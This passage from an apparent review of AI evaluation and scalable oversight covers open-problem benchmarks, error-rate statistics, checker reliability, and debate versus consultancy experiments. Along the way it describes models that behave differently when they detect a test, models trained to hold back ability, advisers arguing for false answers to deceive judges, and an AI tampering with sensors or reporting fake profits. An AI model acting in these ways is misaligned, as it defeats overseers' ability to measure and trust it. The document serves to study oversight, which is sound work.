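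These percentages may greatly understate how close the models came to the optimum. In one family, the answer is a set of points on a 138-by-138 grid that avoids a certain pattern, and the proven limit is the number of points in the grid, 19,044. The reference solution has 3,120 points. Nobody expects such a set to fill the grid, so most of the gap between the two numbers may be impossible to close.

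### Conjectures with a formal proof

Most open problems in mathematics are about whether a general statement is true, not about finding an object that a program can measure. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) therefore requires proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. A model can solve one by proving or disproving it.

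In September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom reported results for five models. Each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers first calculated its spending at another model's prices, which turned out to be about half the real ones. At the correct prices, a third solution cost $405, which was over budget, so they left it out of the 3% score. That solution disproved a 1931 conjecture about sets of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best construction had brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that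 it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if *n* is large enough.

In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. People and AI systems together had solved 17 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's benchmark web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

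The 3% is therefore a loose lower bound on what AI can do with these problems. With unlimited time and money, the best possible score should be 68 out of 68, because either a conjecture or its negation can normally be proved (the exception would be a conjecture that the usual axioms can't settle). Nobody knows the best possible score for one attempt at $300. Scores are still useful for comparing the five models, since all of them had the same problems and limits.

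When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true. The remaining risk is a mistake in translating the conjecture into Lean. Contributors to an open library had already translated 50 of the 68 conjectures, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that an AI system translated for the benchmark.

A failure is harder to interpret, because a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside the benchmark, an AI proof about distances between points that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was that long mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't contain.

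Epoch AI also has a collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which each problem has its own program for checking proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that a solution is included in the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Epoch removed two of these problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions. Epoch also estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. By that estimate, the highest possible score is between 60% and 90%, and a model that stopped improving at 70% might have solved every solvable problem.

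### Questions without a checker

Many unsolved questions can't be stated in Lean. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Rules based on age, views and votes reduced about three million unanswered questions to 33,916, language models narrowed these to 7,685, and people chose the final set. The topics range from pure mathematics to science fiction, where a typical question describes part of a plot and asks for the book's title.

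UQ has no answer key, so language models screen the answers first. These validators check an answer's facts and logic, repeat their judgements, and sometimes have to agree unanimously. Nie and colleagues use them to discard wrong answers before people review the rest, and don't treat a pass as proof that an answer is correct. The best model's answers in 2025 passed on 15% of the questions, or about 75. People had started checking those answers and found some correct ones.

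Most of the answers that pass a validator could be wrong. Suppose a model answers all 500 questions and gets 10 right. A validator that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would pass 9 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so only 16% of the answers it passed would be right. On an exam where the model gets half the answers right, 90% of the answers the same validator passed would be right.

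Nie and colleagues had to develop their validators on questions with known answers, mainly 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that specialists wrote. As models became more capable, their ability to judge answers improved faster than their ability to produce them. The validators' performance also carried over to 30 Stack Exchange questions that had answers. Both findings are encouraging, but neither shows what share of the answers the validators pass on unsolved questions are correct.

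*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also relies on models for the final verdict. It uses 82 unsolved problems from the literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. Seven models worked on them for up to 12 hours each. Four models then reviewed every submission without a reference solution and decided whether it solved the problem, made partial progress or achieved nothing. On average, they judged that GPT-6 Astra had solved 14.0% of the problems and that no other model had solved more than about 7%.

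The four evaluators credited Astra with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions. Its score would be at most 11% if all four had to accept a solution, and at least 18% if one acceptance were enough. All four evaluators were also solvers and graded their own work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each credited themselves with more solutions than any other evaluator gave them, though only by one or two. Every evaluator ranked Astra first, so its lead is fairly convincing. Its 14% score is much less certain, because models often share mistakes.

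The 14% and the 3% were measured on different problems, with different time limits and different evidence that an answer is right, so they don't show that physics and mathematics papers contain easier problems than Erdős's list.

| Benchmark | What it takes for an answer to count | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The Endless Exam | Two programs check the object | A valid answer may be far from the best |
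| FrontierMath: Open Problems | A program accepts it and a mathematician confirms it | The program may miss a right answer, or no answer may exist |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Lean accepts a proof of a fixed statement | The statement may be a bad translation, or a right argument may never get into Lean |
| UQ | Models screen it and people confirm it | The models may throw out right answers before anyone sees them |
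| OpenProblemBench | Model evaluators judge that it solves the problem | The evaluators may overlook the same error |

The stricter the check, the fewer kinds of question a benchmark can include. Lean gives the most reliable verdicts here, but it can't check whether a novel is the one someone half-remembers, though the person who asked might recognise the title immediately.

### Verdicts that arrive later

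These tasks have little in common with health advice. Someone overseeing a search for kissing arrangements doesn't need to understand the model's reasoning or trust its judgement, because a short program can check whether an answer is valid, but no such program exists for health advice. Even if a model broke every record in The Endless Exam, we would know no more about whether patients can safely rely on it.

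This is a good objection to using the scores to measure oversight. But the same tasks can also test evaluation methods, if the researchers withhold the checker's result at first. They could show overseers a proof in ordinary language, ask them whether it is right and how sure they are, and only then look at the result from Lean. The experiment would work equally well with a panel of models, a debate or the validators from UQ in place of the overseers.

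Open problems have an advantage over labelled tests because nobody knows the answer when the overseers give their opinion, so neither they nor the model can have memorised it. Epoch AI notes that no model it had evaluated by the end of October 2026 had a published training cutoff later than June, when all 68 conjectures were still unsolved. OpenProblemBench could also become this kind of test if mathematicians eventually settle some of its problems. They could then check whether the evaluator that accepted 15 of Astra's solutions was too generous or the two that accepted 9 were too strict.

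In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) plan for outcomes that arrive late. Some of their tasks have outcomes that already exist but are hidden from the model, and others depend on new evidence. In the meantime, a judge scores the record of the model's work on six points, including whether the model supported its claims and considered alternatives. The judge doesn't know which model did the work or how it turned out. Once the outcomes are in, researchers can check whether high scores for careful work predicted good results. The outcome scores run from a trivial baseline to the best attainable result, which someone still has to specify.

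Verdicts don't arrive at random, which is a drawback of waiting for them. Two months after Bloom's selection, 17 conjectures had a verdict and 51 did not, and the 17 were probably easier on average. An overseer who judges proofs of those 17 well may do worse on the rest. In UQ, people look mainly at answers that the validators have passed, so their checks show how many of those answers are right but not how many right answers the validators rejected. Experts could estimate that by checking a random sample of rejected answers, though they would spend most of their time on wrong ones.

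The method also requires that answers can eventually be checked. A proof can be checked once somebody formalises it, and a forecast can be checked once its date arrives. Strategic advice that nobody follows may never be checked, and on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, a late judgement may be as unreliable as an early one.

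## Whether output can be called good enough without knowing the best

"Satisfactory" can mean good enough for a particular use or close to the best achievable, and a result can be one without being the other. In the invented medical test, a model gave 74 right answers out of 100 when lay people used it and 88 when doctors carefully supervised it. The 74 is good enough for a clinic that needs 70, though the model could do much better, while even 88 is too low for a clinic that needs 90.

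Bowman and colleagues wrote that an experiment without experts can't measure precisely how satisfactory a result is, and by "satisfactory" they meant close to the best. But someone deciding whether to use a system often needs to know only whether its output meets a fixed standard. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a procedure for setting one up. The system releases some answers and passes the rest to a person. Experts evaluate a sample of pilot answers. Without needing to know the best achievable answer, the organisation then picks the release rule that automates the most work while keeping errors among the released answers below a chosen limit.

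The argument for the other meaning goes back to Cotra's question of whether a model is "doing the best it can". A clinic that is content with the right advice for 74 patients in every 100 doesn't find out that 14 more could have had it, or why they didn't. Perhaps nobody asked the model in the right way, or the model withholds what it knows or uses its ability for something else.

With a fixed standard, it matters which explanation is right. If the model falls short by the same amount in testing and in use, the 74 already reflects the shortfall, and the clinic can rely on it. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the 74 may not describe its behaviour in use at all. The clinic can therefore apply a fixed standard without knowing the ceiling, but it needs some reason to think that the model isn't treating the test as a special case.

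### Choosing a tolerable error rate

A tolerable error rate should follow from what errors cost. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) has a simple example, in which an AI reviewer checks figures taken from company accounts. A full check of one draft takes nine lookups at 3 minutes each, and an error that gets through costs 10 hours. A full check therefore pays if the share of drafts with an error is above

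27 minutes / 600 minutes = 4.5%

Below that error rate, it is cheaper to accept the errors. The rate would be far lower if an error could kill someone. One system may also need several rates, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lets the owner of a workflow choose a separate maximum for each check the system has to pass.

Whether output is good enough also depends on what people would use instead. A clinic might reject a system that misses one emergency in 50. But if its patients would otherwise ask strangers online, who miss one in ten, rejecting the system would do harm.

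### How many clean cases support a claim

Suppose the clinic will accept dangerous advice in at most 1% of cases. It tests *n* independent cases and finds no dangerous advice. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). With 300 clean cases the bound is 0.99%, so the clinic can claim an error rate below 1%. It would need at least 299 clean cases to make that claim, and 2,995 to claim a rate below 0.1%.

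The 95% means that a model with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the test by luck at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's rate is below 1%. A good model can also easily fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the clinic allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. A clinic that wants to allow for one error can plan from the start to test 473 cases, where at most one error also supports the 1% claim.

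The 5% risk of passing a bad model is a choice, and it should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a regulator for whom releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator thinks the model's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. To justify release, a sample with no errors has to be 100 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, which takes 915 cases.

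These figures assume independent cases. Test writers often produce many variants of one scenario, and a model that handles one variant tends to handle the others. If the cases come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the same correction as for correlated judges divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 300 cases are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to a little over 3%.

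The test cases also have to resemble those in use. Suppose 10% of the clinic's real patients are children, but the test includes none. A sample of 300 with no errors limits the error rate among adults to 1%, but the model could be wrong about every child. The overall error rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. Kaur notes more generally that an error-free test places no limit on errors in use without an assumption connecting the two. The Oxford-led study shows how much can depend on that assumption, since the models did well on full written scenarios but people using the same models did badly.

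### When the checker misses errors

A sample can also look clean because the checker missed the errors. Suppose the clinic's checker catches only half of them and never raises a false alarm. If the model gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases, the checker flags 0.5% of all cases, and the chance of seeing no flags in 300 cases is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. The clinic wanted that chance to be at most 5%. At an error rate of 2%, the chance falls to about 5%, so 300 unflagged cases support only a claim of "below 2%". To claim a rate below 1%, the clinic needs 598 unflagged cases.

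| Claimed error rate | Clean cases needed if the checker catches every error | Half of the errors | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 119 | 239 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,197 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 11,982 |

False alarms make the problem much worse. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

share flagged = false alarm rate + (catch rate − false alarm rate) × error rate

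If the checker catches half of the errors and also flags 2% of good answers, it flags 2.48% of the answers from a model with a 1% error rate and 2% of those from a perfect model. These rates are so close that, with about 2,800 cases, a perfect model would have only a 50% chance of passing.

The clinic also has to measure the catch rate by testing the checker on known errors. If the checker finds 10 out of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 30%, so to be safe the clinic would need about 1,000 clean cases for its 1% claim. Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into their test, which uses a small set of human-labelled answers. All the practical methods they compared did worse than the same kind of test with the judge's exact rates.

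A catch rate of one half is not especially pessimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into AI papers.

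Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal work, argues that a reviewer would have to redo the work to find an omission, because nothing in the output points to what is missing. Health advice has the same problem when an answer leaves out a warning that the overseer has never heard of.

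The answer under review can also influence the checker. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists who saw suggested ratings for mammograms and believed they came from an AI. Even among the very experienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. A catch rate measured on checkers who form their own opinion first may therefore be too high for checkers who start from the model's answer.

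These numbers come from planted errors, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how his compare with those in real papers. If a model knows more than its overseers, its real errors could be much harder to catch than planted ones. People can plant only errors they understand, so a checker might catch 70% of those and miss every error that nobody involved understands. A larger sample doesn't help with errors that nobody can recognise. I think this is the most serious weakness of the fixed standard, which removes the need to know the best possible answer but still requires somebody to recognise a bad one.

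### Knowing when to stop

Overseers also have to decide when their method is reliable enough to use. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment did not have to make that decision, because they saw the right answer after each question. The researchers list this as a limitation and planned to let later participants practise on a different task instead.

Without known answers to check against, overseers have to rely on their own confidence, so its calibration matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose two teams of overseers each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, and no more than 5% of the answers they release may be wrong. One team is 95% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 57 are right, and much less confident in the other 40, of which 23 are right. It can release the 60 and look for help with the rest. The other team is 95% confident in all 100, so it concludes that its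 method is ready and releases them all, expecting five errors when there are 20. An underconfident team may never stop testing a method that already works.

Practising on another task would help only if calibration carried over, but the 2022 participants were noticeably better calibrated on one task than on the other. Overseers also have to act on their doubts. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed less with the planted errors than with correct assessments. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after seeing a correct assessment.

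Repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. Suppose overseers adjust their prompts after every error, restart the count and stop after 299 clean cases in a row. If the adjustments do nothing and the error rate stays at 1%, they will still get a clean run eventually, after about 1,900 cases on average. Testing several methods also raises the risk. If ten methods all have an error rate of 1% and each gets its own 299 cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the 5% risk of a false pass among the methods, so each of the ten needs 528 clean cases. That works for a list of methods fixed in advance, but overseers who decide when to stop by looking at the results need a bound that accounts for this.

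In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before. They focus on new kinds because developers can fix or prepare for the failures they know about. The classic estimate of this chance, from 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 1.2%.

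That estimate suits a single look at a sample of fixed size. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that holds at every look simultaneously, with a chosen probability such as 95%, so a developer can check it after each session and stop testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than the bound from the classic method with a simple correction for repeated looks. They also extend it to test tasks that differ from real ones in a known way, and to automatic labels supplemented by some true ones. But the method needs a reliable way to tell whether a session contains a failure. If nobody recognises a failure, it isn't counted as a new kind, and the bound falls as if the failure hadn't happened.

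### Cotra's checks for models beyond the best humans

Cotra's appendix proposes three ways to check whether a stock-picking model that is better than any human is doing its best.

One is to run a sandwiching experiment in which top analysts and ordinary people each train a copy of the model, and both groups get the best available tools, including AI assistants. If the tools work, individual expertise should no longer matter, so the two copies should behave alike. A difference would show that the ordinary people's supervision still lacks something. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence, because both groups might rely on the same assistant and miss whatever it misses.

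Another check uses outcomes, because a good result is usually easier to recognise than to produce, especially after some time has passed. Researchers could train one model on the judgements of assisted analysts and another on which stocks rose over a year, then compare the two. The second model serves as a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. If it does much better, the first model has ability that the analysts' feedback failed to bring out.

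Outcomes are noisy. If a model's stock picks beat the market 55% of the time, it takes about 270 independent picks to have even a 50% chance of showing that the results aren't luck. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so 270 picks from one year provide much less evidence than 270 independent picks.

Cotra's remaining suggestion, which she calls more speculative, is to use tools that look inside the model to work out why it does what it does. She would begin with AlphaGoZero. If professional players learned something new about Go from these tools, they could confirm it by winning more games. Analysts could then use the same tools on the stock-picking model.

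Cotra thought outcomes were a reasonable check on research, but found it "scary" to rely on them entirely for training superhuman models. She warned that it may eventually become too hard to tell even whether an outcome was acceptable, because an AI system could tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to measure it. For example, a stock-picking model with access to the accounts could report profits that don't exist. Outcomes are therefore most useful while people can still measure them in ways the model doesn't control.

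### Which claims the evidence permits

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for this use | Few errors in enough cases from that use, with a known catch rate | Errors that nobody recognises, or a model that behaves differently in use |
| Better than the alternative | Both options on the same cases, with the same checker or measured outcomes | A checker that overlooks one option's kind of mistake |
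| Near the best possible | A proven limit close to the result, or failed attempts to improve it by methods known to work | Ability that none of the attempts can reach |

Showing that one system is better than another can take more evidence than showing that it is acceptable. Kaur calculates that researchers need about 3,700 cases per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 cases without an error are enough to show that one system's rate is below 1%. But a comparison can still be right when the checker is poor. If the checker catches half of each system's errors, the better system still tends to score higher. The comparison fails when the systems make different kinds of mistake and the checker catches one kind more often. For example, if the checker notices wrong details but not omissions, a model that leaves out warnings could easily beat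 one that includes them and sometimes gets a detail wrong.

For "near the best possible", a clean sample is no help, because it shows only that the result is acceptable. Failed attempts to get more out of the model are better evidence, provided the attempts would probably have worked if there had been more to get. Kaur's formula for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour applies here too. Suppose a training method raises the scores of nine in ten models that researchers have deliberately taught to hold back, and appears to help one in ten models that have nothing to hold back. If it fails on a new model, the odds that this model is holding back fall by a factor of

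(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9

Starting from even odds, that leaves a 10% chance that the model is holding back. If the method had worked on only five in ten of the models taught to hold back, the chance would be 36%. The 10% figure assumes that the new model is no better at holding back than the ones researchers made for practice, and Kaur warns that such a result could be much weaker evidence if the model recognises the test. The evidence also covers only what this model can do, and another model or a doctor might still give better advice.

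## Whether a higher score reflects better oversight or a stronger model

Suppose a laboratory gives the same labelled test twice, a year apart, with the same people and oversight technique but a newer model the second time. People and model together score 75 out of 100 the first time and 91 the second. The rise looks like a large improvement in oversight only if one leaves out the scores that people and models get by themselves.

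| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50 | 50 |
| Model alone | 66 | 90 |
| People and model together | 75 | 91 |
| Uplift | 9 | 1 |

Uplift is the joint score minus the better of the two separate scores:

uplift = score together − max(overseer alone, model alone)

On its own, the new model scores 24 points higher than the old one, which more than accounts for the team's 16-point gain. People would have scored 90 by accepting every answer the new model gave, and they added only 1 point to that, compared with the 9 they added to the old model's score. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the new model left only 10 points to gain. But people also gained a smaller share of the available points, 10% with the new model compared with 26% (9 of 34) with the old one.

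The people whom Bowman and colleagues tested in 2022 had an uplift of about 10 points on both tasks.

### An adviser with an assigned side

Uplift doesn't show whether overseers could cope with a model that tries to mislead them. Suppose the people in the example know geography well and correct the old model's mistakes there, but believe whatever it tells them about everything else. They could still get an uplift of 9 points, even though a model that lied to them about medicine would fool them every time.

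Debate researchers therefore use a control called consultancy. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of two answers. The researchers assign that answer at random, so it is right half the time. The overseer, called the judge in these studies, questions the consultant and then chooses an answer. A judge who always agrees with the consultant or who guesses scores 50%. To do better, a judge has to tell good arguments from bad ones or already know the answer, so researchers also need the judge's score without any adviser.

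*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. But an ordinary chatbot chooses which answer to defend, and is usually right.

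### Debates about a hidden text

In a debate, two equally capable advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to oversee AI, hoping it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie. Many later experiments have used questions from QuALITY, the reading test from the 2022 experiment, with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer for each.

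An early study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found that showing people one written argument for each answer didn't make them more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added rebuttals by professional writers. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes per judgement, with access to the text and to selected quotations. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the arguments still didn't help when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

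Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judges. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read it and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy about four months after the debates began and the mix of participants changed over time.

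When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was unconvincing as a consultant for the wrong answer, and judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Consultancy is only a hard test if the adviser can argue well for something false, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that models are worse at this than at arguing for what they believe.

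In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got language models to debate better. Their advisers, versions of GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 candidates for each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive one. The judges again could not see the text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
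|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, two-turn: human judges with limited time to read | 74.8 | – | 72.2 | – |
| Michael: human judges and advisers | about 50 | 74 | 84 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Michael: human judges, GPT-4 advisers | about 50 | 80 | 78 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Khan: human judges, GPT-4-Turbo advisers | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 (estimate) |
| Khan: GPT-4-Turbo as judge and advisers | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

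Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is consistent with debate favouring the truth.

Debate has a negative uplift in the last row of the table. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the text, so someone who trusted it could have asked it directly and scored 16.5 points higher than by judging a debate. Debate is useful only if nobody can trust the model's direct answer. In that case, the comparison with consultancy is more informative than uplift.

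### Why the results differ

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the arguments, and the same model and three weaker ones judged them. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but its results against the judge working alone were much less consistent.

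When the researchers hid a text from the judges, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All the judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On questions without a hidden text, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than alone.

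Hidden information probably explains much of this. A judge who hasn't read a story can hardly answer questions about it, and one genuine quotation may be enough to reveal the answer. Some of the gain from debate therefore comes from giving the judge facts, not from helping the judge weigh arguments. Parrish's judges could search the text themselves, so the arguments could add less. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the facts, so a debate can add only reasoning.

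Reasoning is also harder to verify than a quotation, because software can confirm that a sentence appears in a story, but the judge has to work out whether a step in an argument is valid. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct.

How much a judge benefits from a debate depends on how capable the judge is. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much, while Gemini 1.5 Pro benefited little because it was as capable as the debaters. They consider the two judges in between the most relevant to oversight, and those judges gained little or nothing from debate on questions where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

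The size of debate's advantage also depends on which form of consultancy it is compared with. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a version in which the judge hears a consultant for each side, but the consultants don't respond to each other.

| Questions | One consultant | One for each side | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
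| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate scores 9 points higher than a single consultant on both the easy and the hard questions. On the easy questions, nearly all of that lead comes from hearing both sides, and letting the advisers respond to each other adds only 0.3 points. On the hard questions, the exchange adds 3.7 points, which is more encouraging because oversight is mainly for hard questions.

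Work with newer models has not settled whether debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when weak judges provide the reward for stronger models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) takes account of what judges believed before the debate. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Measuring the effect of debate requires knowing that both judges started at about 85%. The scores after debate alone could suggest that it helped both, since even 79% is far better than guessing between two answers.

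### Rewarding the truth

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the adviser chose its own side. On the tasks with a hidden text, it chose the right answer 88% of the time. Judges agreed with a lone consultant about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In debates, they rejected far more of the wrong choices but also somewhat more of the right ones, and they were less accurate overall on these tasks than with a lone consultant.

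Suppose an adviser is right 88% of the time. One judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Another accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

judge who hardly discriminates: 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 80.4%

judge who discriminates: 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.6 = 77.6%

The second judge catches six times as many errors but has lower accuracy, because right answers are so common that wrongly rejecting a small share of them adds more mistakes than the extra catches remove.

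*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case called OpenTrust, in which the judge always accepts the answer the adviser chooses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so with it as the adviser, OpenTrust would be over 90% accurate on them without any oversight.

They propose measuring how much an adviser gains by arguing for the truth. For each question, the adviser argues for the true answer in one conversation and for the false answer in another. After each, the judge gives a probability that the answer the adviser defended is right. The agent score difference (ASD) is

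ASD = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing the case for it, and p_false is the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing the case for that answer. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29.

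The next table compares OpenTrust with a more sceptical judge, for an adviser that chooses the right answer 90% of the time.

| | p_true | p_false | Average probability given to the true answer | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0 |
| Sceptical judge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.39 |

If developers then train the adviser to win the judge's agreement, lies are rewarded as much as the truth under OpenTrust, so nothing in the training keeps the adviser truthful 90% of the time. The sceptical judge rewards the truth more, so training favours honesty. ASD measures that difference in reward, while judge accuracy depends partly on how honest the adviser already is.

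When identical debaters speak simultaneously, swapping their sides does not change the transcript. The judge's two probabilities then add up to 1, and ASD increases with the judge's confidence in the truth. Judge accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure for this kind of debate, but a poor one for comparing such debates with methods that use a single adviser.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the advisers were stronger models, some with a calculator. To avoid infinite values, the researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which makes the score equal to 2 × (p_true − p_false).

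| Method | Score | p_true − p_false |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate did best, but its lead over the judge alone was modest, and the experiment used only one judge model. Consultancy did very badly. The researchers suspect that a judge is easier to manipulate when it asks questions, since the single-argument method, which had no questions, did much better. But the consultants also had different instructions from the advisers who gave a single argument, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

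ASD also depends on the models' ability. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.24 by itself because it could often recognise the right answer, and a more capable judge would probably score higher under the same method. A fair comparison of methods therefore still needs the same judge and advisers. An average can also hide rare cases in which lying works very well, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should look at the worst scores too.

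### Tests that track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised a broader objection to the tests that oversight researchers use. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 ability tests into a single score, using the pattern that explained most of the variation between models. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by that score. The correlation was 88.8% for QuALITY and 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, though a combined score usually correlates more strongly with other tests than a single test does.

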